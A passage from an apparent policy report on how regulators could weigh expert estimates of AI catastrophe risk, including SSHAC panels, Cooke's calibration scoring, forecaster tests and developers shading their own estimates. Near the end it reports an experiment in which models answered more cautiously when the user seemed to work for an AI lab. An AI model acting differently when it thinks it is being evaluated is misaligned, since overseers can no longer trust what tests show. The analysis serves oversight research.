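The sponsors warned in a preface that rigid equal weighting could let a single outlier determine the final hazard. One sponsor, EPRI, represented companies that would generally gain from lower hazard estimates. That is a reason to look closely at how the committee treated outliers, but it isn't evidence of bias. The commission and the Department of Energy were also sponsors, and a National Research Council panel reviewed a draft.

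### Advocates, evaluators and an owner

The committee defined four levels of study. A sponsor chooses a level based on how contentious and important the issue is, how much money is available, and what concerns regulators and the public have. The most thorough studies could cost more than a million dollars.

| Level | How the study gathers views | Who weighs the competing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reads the published work | The integrator |
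| 2 | The integrator also contacts specialists | The integrator |
| 3 | The integrator brings specialists together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | An expert panel hears the debate and gives formal assessments | Each panel member, with an integrator combining the results |

At level 4, the organisers separate the people who argue for a model from those who judge it. A proponent defends one hypothesis, as scientists normally do. A resource expert explains a particular dataset or method, such as a map of nearby faults. An evaluator questions both, compares all the hypotheses and gives each one a weight. The same person can switch roles, but everyone must know which role they are playing at the time. At an earthquake study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent".

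The committee tried this at its ground-motion workshops. Even after thorough discussion, participants disagreed about which single model they would use, but they gave very similar answers when asked to spread weights across the models. Asking each expert for a single favourite can therefore exaggerate how much a panel disagrees.

Each evaluator then gives her own view, including her uncertainty, and estimates how views are distributed across the whole informed technical community. "Informed" here means that she has to imagine what other specialists would think if they had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. The committee wanted the final distribution to include the "center, the body, and the range" of those views, so the distribution had to cover unusual interpretations as well as popular ones.

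The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts may accept the same model, accept the same probability distribution, agree that a combined distribution represents their panel's views, or agree that it represents the wider community's views. The committee aimed for the last, which it considered the easiest to reach, so panel members don't have to agree about earthquakes. An expert who rejects a model can still accept that a fifth of her informed colleagues would support it.

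A named integrator produces the final distribution and has to defend it in public. At level 4, the integrator may be a small team, whose members also run the discussions and show the experts how their preliminary answers affect the calculated hazard. The committee insisted on a named integrator because responsibility in earlier studies had been spread so widely that it was unclear who was accountable for the result. The sponsor owns the study as property, but the integrator is accountable for its content. The integrator isn't supposed to overrule the panel as a "super-expert".

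Peer reviewers check both the science and the procedure. The committee strongly recommended involving them early, because reviewers who see only a draft of the final report cannot change how the integrator chose or questioned the experts. It admitted that early involvement makes reviewers somewhat less independent. The project leader selects the reviewers, possibly with the sponsor.

### From one-fifth to one-hundredth

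Budnitz and colleagues define outliers as experts whose interpretations differ significantly from the rest of the panel's and are "not well supported by logic or data". An expert who disagrees with everyone but has good evidence doesn't meet this definition. The integrator should first use discussion to check whether the disagreement is real, since it may come from a misunderstood question. If it is real, she can still weight the experts equally, provided that this represents the wider community fairly. If it clearly doesn't, she may weight them unequally.

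In the invented example of five hazard estimates, equal weighting gives the fifth expert one-fifth of the weight. But if the integrator concludes that only one in a hundred informed specialists would share his view, and she is representing that community rather than the panel, she should give his view a weight of 1/100. The mean then falls from 21 times the others' estimate to about twice that estimate.

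If 1% of specialists hold a view, a random panel of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. When it does, weighting the members' favourite models equally gives the view at least 20% of the weight, twenty times its share of the community. Otherwise, equal weighting leaves the view out completely. An integrator who follows the community standard should give it 1% in either case. In principle, the standard protects dissenters as well as limiting their influence, because an official can't remove a view from the result just by keeping its supporters off the panel.

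But the integrator can't poll specialists to find out what they would think after months of shared data and discussion, so she has to judge whether the right share is one in a hundred or one in fifty. On the AI panel in the worked example, that judgment would determine the verdict, because the average passes the limit once the sixth expert's weight exceeds about 1.4%.

### Who joins, and who loses their weight

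The commission's later guidelines base selection on ability and conduct, not on the size of a person's estimate. Evaluators need a strong technical background in a relevant subject and must be willing to take in new information, change their minds and argue courteously. For a study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the organisers chose ten experts from 70 candidates.

The grounds for reducing an expert's weight also concern conduct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises integrators to use unequal weights only if an expert clearly refuses to act as an objective evaluator and attempts to solve the problem have failed. In an extreme case, the integrator can set the weight to zero, which removes the expert's assessment from the result even if the expert stays on the panel. The guidelines also warn against excluding an interpretation because someone dislikes its consequences.

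A rule about conduct is harder to abuse than one that lets an official exclude high numbers. It still leaves room for bias, because an expert who keeps defending an unpopular view can look like a proponent who won't evaluate the alternatives. Colleagues may also find an expert disruptive when she is the only person raising a serious problem. An integrator should therefore be able to name something the expert failed to do, such as examine a rival model, beyond refusing to change her conclusion.

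### What the later guidelines changed

By 2012, the commission had seen many people misunderstand the term "the informed technical community". Some thought integrators were supposed to run an opinion poll. It therefore changed the aim to representing "technically defensible interpretations" of the available data, models and methods. Integrators must still consider the wider community's views, but they have to justify the weights they give to models and any decision to leave one out.

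The change matters for a lone expert with strong evidence. If the integrator weights each view by how many experts would likely support it, the lone expert's view may get 1% of the weight until colleagues are persuaded. If the integrator instead judges how well each interpretation explains the data, she can give the same view much more weight. But she can also dismiss it entirely by calling it indefensible, so the reviewers have to check her reasons. In the most thorough studies, a review panel reports after each workshop, the study team responds in writing, and at the end the panel confirms whether the team has justified its technical decisions.

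In a level 3 study under the 2012 guidelines, a team of evaluators holds at least three workshops, on the important issues and available data, on rival models, and on the team's preliminary results. The team then builds a single distribution that every member must be willing to defend, which avoids weighting one member's final estimate against another's. Outsiders can't see from the final model what each member contributed, so they can't work out whose estimate was pivotal. At level 4, the evaluators' assessments remain separate until the integrator combines them.

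In 2018, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the earlier documents with its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* as the guide for new studies. The guidelines draw on experience in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. They add guidance for the two simpler levels and a stricter framework for deciding when to update an old study.

### A Swiss objection

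The first level 4 study outside the United States covered four nuclear plant sites in Switzerland. Its mean hazard estimates, published in 2004, were higher than those from about 15 years earlier. In 2005, Klügel argued on behalf of the plant owners that the procedure led to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". On this view, if every expert has to allow for every credible model, the range keeps growing and extreme possibilities pull the mean up.

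The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which helped create the procedure, considers the criticism refuted. The organisation that managed the Swiss project traced most of the increase to the old studies, which had mishandled the natural variability of shaking and contained a calculation error. That explains the increase well, but Klügel's concern could still apply in other cases, because a mean is sensitive to high estimates and the procedure requires evaluators to include the full credible range.

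The plant owners also had less contact with the study than usual. The Swiss regulator hired the peer reviewers, who reported to it rather than to the project's managers. This made the reviewers more independent of the companies but left the companies with little understanding of how the experts reached their results. The commission now recommends that sponsors attend the workshops as observers. It also faults the project for asking experts to judge uncertain soil properties when further measurements at the sites would probably have been more useful.

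### Did the results become more stable?

In the commission's account, the best evidence that estimates are stable from one panel to the next comes from studies of volcanic risk at Yucca Mountain. In 1996, a panel of experts estimated the chance of an eruption disrupting the repository. A second panel repeated the work in 2008 with better methods and new data, including results from boreholes drilled to investigate magnetic anomalies. The two panels' distributions had similar centres and ranges, and the differences between them didn't significantly change the estimated risk.

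The second panel's results were similar to the first's, which is encouraging because twelve years of new evidence could have exposed serious gaps in the first assessment. But six of the eight experts on the second panel had also sat on the first. The commission expects any group of suitable experts to produce the same result under its procedure, and panels with so many members in common can't test that claim. The results might be similar because the procedure works, or because people tend to keep their opinions. Two panels with no members in common, working on the same site at the same time, would provide a better test.

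Budnitz and colleagues proposed a version of that test, in which the procedure succeeds if different groups using it independently get results that overlap within their uncertainty. This standard is lenient for rare events. One AI panel might give a range of 0.00001 to 0.002 and another 0.0005 to 0.1. These ranges overlap, but the first panel's average could easily be below a limit of 0.001 and the second's far above it.

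The commission also tried to avoid conflicting results by jointly sponsoring a single study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States with the Department of Energy and EPRI. The study, finished in 2011, was meant to replace the two old source models. Shared sponsorship makes it harder for any of the sponsors to disown the result later. But it also removes the kind of comparison between separate studies that showed, in the 1980s, how much the Livermore and EPRI results depended on procedure.

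### How well the procedure fits AI

Someone has to decide who belongs to the informed community on AI risk before an integrator can represent it. Earthquake studies draw on recognised fields such as seismology and geology, but an AI panel might draw on machine-learning researchers, security specialists, forecasters or safety staff at AI companies. These groups give very different estimates.

The choice of community could make the committee's correction for outliers increase an outlier's weight instead of reducing it. Suppose the community consists of AI researchers and half of them would support the sixth expert's 0.05, as the latest AI Impacts survey loosely suggests. Her weight then rises from one-sixth to one-half, and the panel's average rises from 0.0086 to 0.025. If the community consists of superforecasters instead, she might have few supporters, and her weight could fall far enough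 for the regulator to accept the result. Defining the community therefore gives someone nearly as much power as choosing the panel.

A second difficulty is making sure an AI panel is "informed". The organisers of earthquake studies give all evaluators the same database. For Yucca Mountain, it included about 15 years of site research, with evidence from more than 50 trenches dug to look for traces of past earthquakes. The most relevant evidence about a new AI model often belongs to its developer. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that outsiders can get access to some of it. A panel would need similar access, and other specialists would need to see enough of the evidence to check the panel's conclusions.

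Experts can also test earthquake models against data. Even where large earthquakes are rare, instruments record the shaking from smaller ones, and an expert whose model badly overpredicts that shaking has to explain why. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no close equivalent to this test, because there are no smaller extinctions to measure. If the integrator asked the sixth expert to support 0.05 with data, that expert might offer only an argument, but the expert who gave 0.00001 might have nothing better, so the integrator should ask both. In practice, people who want the release will mostly challenge the high estimate, since removing the low one would barely change the average.

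The procedure is more promising for parts of the problem that people can test. Evaluators could compare rival models of how often attackers get past a company's safeguards, or how much an AI system helps a novice carry out a laboratory task. Proponents would have to explain their predictions, and new experiments could show that some are wrong. The panel would still need judgment to turn those results into a probability of catastrophe.

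A regulator would also have to change her decision rule, because the committee deals with outliers by adjusting their weights, which the worst-case rule doesn't use. She could apply the limit to the mean of the community's distribution, or to a high percentile such as the 95th. On the worked panel, the sixth expert's view would not affect the 95th percentile if 1% of the community shared it, but would raise it to 0.05 if 6% did.

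Separating advocates from evaluators should be easier to apply to AI than the community standard. Even people as far apart as Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics and concerned forecasters might agree on how informed opinion is divided, as the committee hoped earthquake experts would. The regulator would then have a fair description of what people believe, but if most of them share the same mistake, her estimate of the risk would still be wrong.

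Time is a more practical obstacle. The committee wanted results to remain stable for five to ten years, and the first volcanic study at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years. Later studies for the repository, on subjects such as groundwater and corrosion, took about a year each because the organisers used panels of four or five people and limited the number of questions. Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months. Even a one-year study could therefore end after the company had replaced the model being studied, and the evaluators would have to decide which of their judgments still applied to the new model.

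## What tests could decide which estimates are admitted?

In the earthquake studies, an integrator judged how much each expert's view should count. An admitting body could replace some of that judgment with a test announced in advance and applied to every estimate. It might check the reasoning behind an estimate, score the expert on questions with known answers, compare her model with the data, or ask who pays her. These tests exclude different experts. For the panel in the worked example, only excluding the sixth expert, whose estimate is 0.05, would affect the result under the worst-case rule.

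### Published reasoning

The least demanding test requires experts to publish their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to check it. The admitting body's reviewers would look for errors and gaps but wouldn't have to agree with the conclusion. This is easiest when experts have built their estimates from steps. Murray and colleagues point out that numbers for each step help to show where two people disagree. But there is little data on harm AI has caused, so reviewers can seldom compare a model with events. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk.

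The test can still leave a wide range of estimates. In the earlier five-step example, a company's consultant could cite a source for the lowest figure at every step, and a critic could cite one for the highest. Both would pass, although their totals would differ by a factor of 243. The company can also pay for a long, well-referenced report, while an expert whose evidence is confidential can't publish it. The sixth expert would probably pass if she had time to write up her argument.

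### Cooke's classical model

A stricter test is whether an expert's stated uncertainty has matched reality before. The best-developed version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it for volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety.

The analyst first asks the experts calibration questions from their own field, to which they don't know the answers. In an American study of food poisoning, one question was how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.) For each question, the expert gives three values, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

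The analyst then measures how far the results depart from those shares. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N questions, a share sₖ of true answers in bin k and an expected share pₖ, the departure is

T = 2N [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

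An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide intervals, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For one question it is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where rₖ is the share of the plausible range that bin k takes up, and the analyst averages this over all the questions. Narrow intervals score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but it falls to zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

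Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Departure T | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.55 | 0.0036 |

B's 90% intervals contained the true value only four times in ten. B is twice as informative as A but gets less than 1% of A's weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

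The regulator's decision would depend on how the experts scored on ten questions that may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. On the worked panel, if the first five experts score like A and the sixth like B, the sixth expert's weight is 0.13%, the linear pool is 0.00039, and the regulator accepts. If the first five score like B and the sixth like A, her weight is 97%, the pool is 0.048, and the regulator rejects.

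The cut-off works as the admission rule. The analyst sets it at whichever value gives the resulting pool, scored as if it were an expert, the best combined score on the calibration questions. This can exclude almost everyone. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, and in 12 of them a common version of the method gave a single expert all the weight.

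### Does scoring the experts work?

Researchers would ideally check a method of weighting experts against the quantities the experts were asked to assess, but those are rarely observed. Instead, they use some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the others to test the result. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports this test for 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in five million.

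The weighted pools' advantage came from sharper distributions. On the held-back questions, they were much more informative than the equally weighted pools, but their average calibration score was slightly worse, 0.43 compared with 0.54. A regulator whose decision depends on the far tail of a distribution might prefer the equally weighted pools for their better calibration.

The method's supporters have also mostly judged it by the measure it uses to set weights, a product of scores. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights on that measure in 44 of 45 studies. The method has some support on other measures, though. Colson and Cooke cite 75 million test predictions in which the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

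Even if the method is good on average, it may treat a particular expert arbitrarily. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible selection of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. The researchers conclude that such tests validate the weighting method but not any specific set of weights. A dissenter who is turned away will ask why she in particular failed, so an admitting body needs assurance about the specific weights it uses.

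More questions would help, but the number needed may be more than anyone could write. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. The studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used between 7 and 17 questions.

The scores also assume that surprises on different questions are independent. About three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail a calibration test at the 5% level, but even a well-calibrated expert can fail if many questions share a cause, because one surprise can push all the answers into the same bins. In Calleo's simulations of such cases, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should fail 5%. Under the same model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of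 questions counts as at most about 15 independent ones.

Calibration tests have a serious problem in AI because most of the obvious questions concern benchmark scores, spending and adoption, which all depend on the general pace of progress. An expert who misjudged that pace in one year could fail twenty questions at once. Someone who wanted her off the panel would only have to propose many questions about that year.

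An interested party can also exploit the method without tampering with the questions. An expert recruited by a competitor can answer every calibration question honestly, earn a large weight, and then report 0.05 for catastrophe without believing it. The calibration questions measure how well she judges her own uncertainty, so her answers can't show whether her catastrophe estimate is honest.

### Short-term forecasting records

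An admitting body that doesn't want to write its own questions could use public forecasting records and admit only people who have done well in tournaments, where the organisers do the scoring. This would exclude most specialists, who have never entered a tournament, and favour people who enjoy forecasting and have time for it.

Using forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions to decide which long-term risk estimates to admit would be a reasonable compromise if that skill carried over. The one large AI tournament with results so far offers little evidence that it does, since accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

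Estimates of very small probabilities also take many events to test. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 59 independent events and none of them happens. The chance of that would be just under 5% if her numbers were right, so a tester could start to doubt her. But a tester would need about 36,000 events to tell a forecaster whose events happen with probability 0.0008, below the tolerance limit, from one whose events happen with probability 0.0012, above it.

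A forecaster with a stake in the decision can also pass a calibration test while misleading the people who rely on her forecasts. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who must pass such a test, in which events she gives a 70% chance must happen about 70% of the time. In their example, each day's weather has a 0.8 probability of matching the previous day's. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster who mixes those cases and says only 60% or 40% can also pass. In the long run, the forecasts that pass are exactly those that merge the honest ones while keeping the averages right.

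A company could get its riskiest updates approved by reporting the average risk for every update. In an invented case, half of a company's software updates carry a 20% chance of a serious incident and half carry 2%, and its analyst knows which are which. The regulator blocks any update with a risk above 12%. If the analyst reports truthfully, the regulator blocks half the updates. If she reports 11% for every update, the regulator approves them all, and 11% of them lead to serious incidents, so her estimates are perfectly calibrated.

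### Can any test catch a bluffer?

The analyst in that case knew the risks. Economists and statisticians have also written many papers on whether a test based on outcomes can catch someone who knows nothing. In the usual setup, Alice designs the test, and Bob has no information about the events but knows how she will judge him. Alice wants an expert who reports honestly to have a good chance of passing, say 90%.

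With one event, if experts may announce any probability, Bob can pass Alice's test by announcing 0.5. An honest expert might also announce 0.5, in which case each outcome has a probability of 0.5. If Alice failed that announcement on either outcome, she would fail the honest expert half the time, so she has to pass it whatever happens.

A longer record can expose a forecaster who says fifty-fifty every day, for example after a month of rain. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can eventually be calibrated whatever the weather does. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), later work extended this result to every test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes that followed.

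Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove an even more general version, in which experts may announce any opinion that satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms for subjective probability. Their proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. Nature picks the process that generates the events, and Bob picks a way of randomising over theories. If Bob knew which process Nature had picked, he could announce it and pass with a probability of 90%, as Alice requires of her test. Under technical conditions that the proof establishes, the minmax theorem of game theory then implies that a single random strategy gives Bob almost a 90% chance of passing, whichever process Nature picks.

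A test that is fair to real experts can't be relied on to fail fakes unless someone restricts what experts may forecast. Suppose experts are forecasting a single event. Alice, the tester, knows that its true probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, and she requires them to announce one of the two. She fails anyone whose forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.1. A real expert passes 90% of the time, while Bob, a fake, can guarantee himself only a 50% chance of passing, by choosing his forecast with a coin toss.

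Theorists have found restrictions on forecasts that work for long sequences. Pomatto and colleagues show that Alice can succeed if she allows only opinions that would converge, given enough data, with any other opinion compatible with them at the start. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a working test for processes in which the order of outcomes carries no information, such as draws from an urn whose contents stay the same. Both conditions are hard to defend for AI. Each generation of models differs from the last, so the order matters, and a regulator can't wait for opinions to converge. Restricting what people may forecast also controls the range of estimates. A ban on estimates above 1%, for example, would settle the worked panel's verdict by itself.

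Alice can test Bob better if she examines his whole theory, including what he would have predicted had events gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this kind that no random strategy can be sure of passing. The guarantee is limited, because Bob can prepare for any finite list of processes and be almost certain to pass under each of them. Still, the result gives the admitting body a reason to ask experts for complete models instead of single numbers.

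A test can also use payments to screen out charlatans. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023), the person being tested receives a fee, names the outcome they consider least likely and pays a penalty if it occurs. If experts differ from charlatans only in what they already know, charlatans will accept any contract that every expert would accept. A contract can deter charlatans if real experts can learn more before they answer. Suppose there are two outcomes, the fee is $45 and the penalty is $100. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to pay $50, which is more than the fee, so he declines. An expert with the same belief can run a pilot study that cuts her chance of paying the penalty to three in eight. She then expects to pay $37.50, which is $7.50 less than the fee, so she accepts if the study costs less than $7.50.

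The contract doesn't deter a charlatan who is confident that he knows the answer, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan while keeping every expert. The contract also needs an outcome that people can observe and a penalty that someone can collect, so it can't be applied to extinction. It could work for shorter-term questions, such as whether a red team will break a safeguard within a month. It rests on the idea that expertise lies in knowing how to find out the answer, which would favour people who can run their own experiments on a model.

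*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) summarises results showing that a tester can identify the better informed of two forecasters, even though she couldn't have certified either one alone. But a body deciding which estimates to admit can't assume that the forecaster who is better informed about this year's events is also right about an unprecedented one.

### Plausibility given the data

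All the tests so far judge the expert or her reasoning. A statistician might prefer to judge the estimate, and drop any model that makes the observed data too unlikely. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a rule of this kind for people who learn while holding a set of probabilities. It keeps model m only if

likelihood of the data under m ≥ α × the highest likelihood under any model in the set,

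where the cut-off α lies between 0 and 1. The rule has the attraction of ignoring who proposed a model and why.

On the worked panel, the data are years without a catastrophe. If the risk is the same every year, the sixth expert's estimate of 0.05 over ten years gives each such year a probability of about 0.995, and the lowest estimate gives it almost 1. With the cut-off α at 0.1, it takes about 450 years without a catastrophe to exclude her. At 0.5 it takes 135 years, at 0.9 about 21, and at 0.99 only two. Whoever sets α therefore decides whether she is ever excluded. A cut-off of 0.99 would exclude her soon, but on evidence that hardly distinguishes her from the other experts.

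A single catastrophe would instead exclude the other five experts at any of these cut-offs, because the sixth had given it a probability at least 60 times as high as any of theirs. But that result would come too late to be of much use to the regulator.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, also economists, start from a baseline model and take seriously the alternatives that are hard to distinguish from it with the available data. They measure this difficulty by how often someone would pick the wrong model. Suppose the probability of catastrophe over ten years is 0.0002 in the baseline model and 0.05 in the alternative. A regulator who sees whether a catastrophe has happened by then, and picks the model that fits better, will be wrong about 47.5% of the time on average. That is barely better than a coin toss, so the 0.05 estimate stays in the set.

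For rare events, a sensible plausibility rule mostly protects dissenters. It can exclude them only if their models also predict something more frequent. Suppose one expert's model implies a 50% chance each year of a serious but survivable incident, and her colleague's implies 5%. After four years without an incident, her likelihood is less than 8% of his, so a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude her. She could reply that she was wrong about small incidents but right about catastrophe, and submit a revised model. An expert who expects no danger until AI passes a certain level of ability would not need to revise her model, because its predictions so far are the same as an optimist's and it therefore has the same likelihood.

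Someone with a stake in the result could influence it by choosing the data. For example, a company that holds most of the records on incidents involving its own models could release only those from months with few incidents.

### The courtroom test

Judges in the United States already decide which expert opinions a jury may hear. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Published studies of patients had found no link, but the families' experts reanalysed the data and disagreed. Lower courts excluded these experts because other scientists didn't generally accept their method.

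The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not a strict requirement, and told judges to assess the reliability of the method themselves. It suggested they ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives the wrong answer, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. When the case returned to the appeals court, the families' experts failed under the new approach too. Since a 2023 amendment, the federal rules have explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not meets the standard.

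A strict judge would have trouble admitting anyone on the panel in the worked example, because nobody can test an estimate of AI catastrophe directly or knows the error rate of the methods behind it. Excluding all six experts would leave the range empty, and the worst-case rule would then allow every release. In practice, a judge would probably exclude only some of the experts, because judges usually examine an expert when the other side objects. A company with good lawyers would challenge the estimate of 0.05, but nobody would challenge the estimate of 0.00001.

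Courts also have a safeguard that the worst-case rule lacks. After a judge admits an expert, the other side can cross-examine her and the jury can find her unconvincing. The Supreme Court relied on this safeguard when it said that cross-examination was an appropriate way to attack shaky but admissible evidence. Under the worst-case rule, no one weighs an estimate after it is admitted, so a regulator who admits a doubtful estimate has already decided the case.

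### Financial interests

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances can cause cancer. It asks scientists to declare their interests before they join a working group. Someone with essential knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist", but may not draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

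The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has similar arrangements. Under its 2017 independence policy, it screens experts' declarations, bars people with investments in affected companies from its panels, and requires a two-year gap after certain kinds of work for industry. It also limits how much of an expert's research budget may come from private sources. People with conflicts can still give evidence at a hearing.

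Letting people speak but not vote would work well for AI. A company's engineers could explain their unpublished safety tests to the panel, but their own estimates would stay out of the admissible range. The panel would keep most of the information it would lose if it excluded the engineers entirely.

The rules mainly catch financial interests, which leaves an obvious gap. An AI researcher may have built a career on warning about catastrophe, or on dismissing those warnings, and may work for a charity whose donors share her view. A company can also find an unpaid academic who sincerely believes the risk is tiny, as drug companies found researchers who already favoured their methods. He would have nothing to declare. The sixth expert would also pass if she works for a non-profit with no ties to the industry, even if a competitor suggested her.

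Panels screened for conflicts of interest can still disagree. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The two bodies asked somewhat different questions and admitted different evidence. IARC reviews only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished ones from manufacturers. IARC's rule about public evidence probably contributed more to the disagreement than the rules about who sat on the panels.

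A regulator might instead accept that experts have interests and choose experts whose interests conflict. In a model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that Valsecchi describes, a decision-maker always benefits from hearing two fully informed experts with opposite biases, though she never learns the whole truth. That benefit depends on her being free to interpret what they say. If she has committed to the worst-case rule, the expert with the higher estimate determines the verdict and the other expert has no effect on it.

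### Who chooses the test?

Suppose the sixth expert has published her argument and has no financial ties to the industry, but did badly on ten calibration questions. She is admitted under the first and last of these tests and excluded under Cooke's. An official who may choose freely among the tests can therefore choose the verdict and defend either choice on principle. Each test also leaves room for discretion, because someone has to write the calibration questions, set α, define a conflict of interest and appoint the reviewers. Cooke and colleagues report that in the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of calibration questions took longer than generating them, even though no company was waiting for a product to be approved.

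One response is to check whether the tests themselves work, which Cooke's supporters have done more thoroughly than anyone else. But their evidence comes from questions with known answers. To apply it to AI catastrophe, a regulator has to assume that people who judge their uncertainty well on ordinary questions also do so on an unprecedented one, and she can't check that assumption by asking more ordinary questions.

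Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would settle very little in time to help. If a regulator thinks the sixth expert's 0.05 and the other five experts' average of 0.00032 are equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe should lower her confidence in the sixth expert only from 50% to about 49%.

Choosing the test before the estimates arrive would only partly limit the official's freedom, because he already knows from published surveys that requiring a tournament record will probably give him a low range and requiring familiarity with AI safety research will probably give him a high one. Critics could reasonably ask whether he would keep his requirement if the two groups' estimates were swapped.

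## What happens when the developer supplies the estimates?

An AI company assessing its own model has a financial stake in the result, which an official who convenes a panel can avoid. Companies make most first assessments today, so the estimate used in a release decision usually comes from an interested party that also holds most of the evidence needed to check it.

### The developer's own limit

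A release brings a company revenue, customers and investment. If it led to a catastrophe, the company would pay for only part of the damage. The tolerance limit b / (b + L) from the first section counts the whole benefit b and the whole loss L. If the company receives a share g of the benefit and bears a share s of the loss, release is worth it to the company whenever its own estimate p satisfies

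p ≤ gb / (gb + sL).

In the worked example, b is 1 and L is 999. A company that gets 10% of the benefit and bears 1% of the loss has a limit of about 0.0099, ten times the regulator's. Its executives could want to release the model without being wrong about the risk, because the plain average of all six experts' estimates is 0.0086, which is below the company's limit. But the regulator's limit is 0.001, so to get her approval they would need to show her a lower estimate than the one they believe.

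The gap depends on the ratio of g to s and could be small. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations. A company that kept 2% of the benefit and bore 2% of the loss would have the same limit as the regulator. But s is capped, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion could cover at most 1% of a $100 trillion catastrophe. Extinction would also kill the company's executives, but each executive's own life would be only one of the eight billion lost.

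### Choices short of lying

A company can substantially lower its published estimate without writing anything false. In an invented case, a company's analysts privately put the risk at 0.002, twice the limit. They attribute 0.0008 to loss of control, 0.0007 to pathogens and 0.0005 to cyberattacks. The company leaves out cyberattacks because there is no agreed way to model them, which lowers the total to 0.0015. Two respected studies disagree about how often safeguards fail, and the company uses the more favourable one, which cuts the total by a fifth, to 0.0012. Its outside advisers happen to be a little more optimistic than average, and consulting them takes off another fifth. The company publishes an estimate of 0.00096, and the regulator accepts it because it is below the limit.

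Each of these decisions has a reasonable defence, and real assessments involve similar decisions. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found this odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough.

Who runs the tests can also matter. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. A developer's own staff could therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public will. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised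 the user, but newer ones no longer do.

A developer can also choose when to stop testing. If a model that ought to fail a safety test has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that runs the test up to five times, with only trivial changes in between, has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁵). Retesting after a real repair is good practice, but an outsider who sees only the last result can't tell whether the developer fixed the model or just kept retesting it.

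Finally, the developer chooses how to word the result. The company with an estimate of 0.00096 could describe the risk as "below one in a thousand", "about one in a thousand" or simply "low". All three are accurate, but the first sounds most like a passing result.

### Banks that grade their own loans

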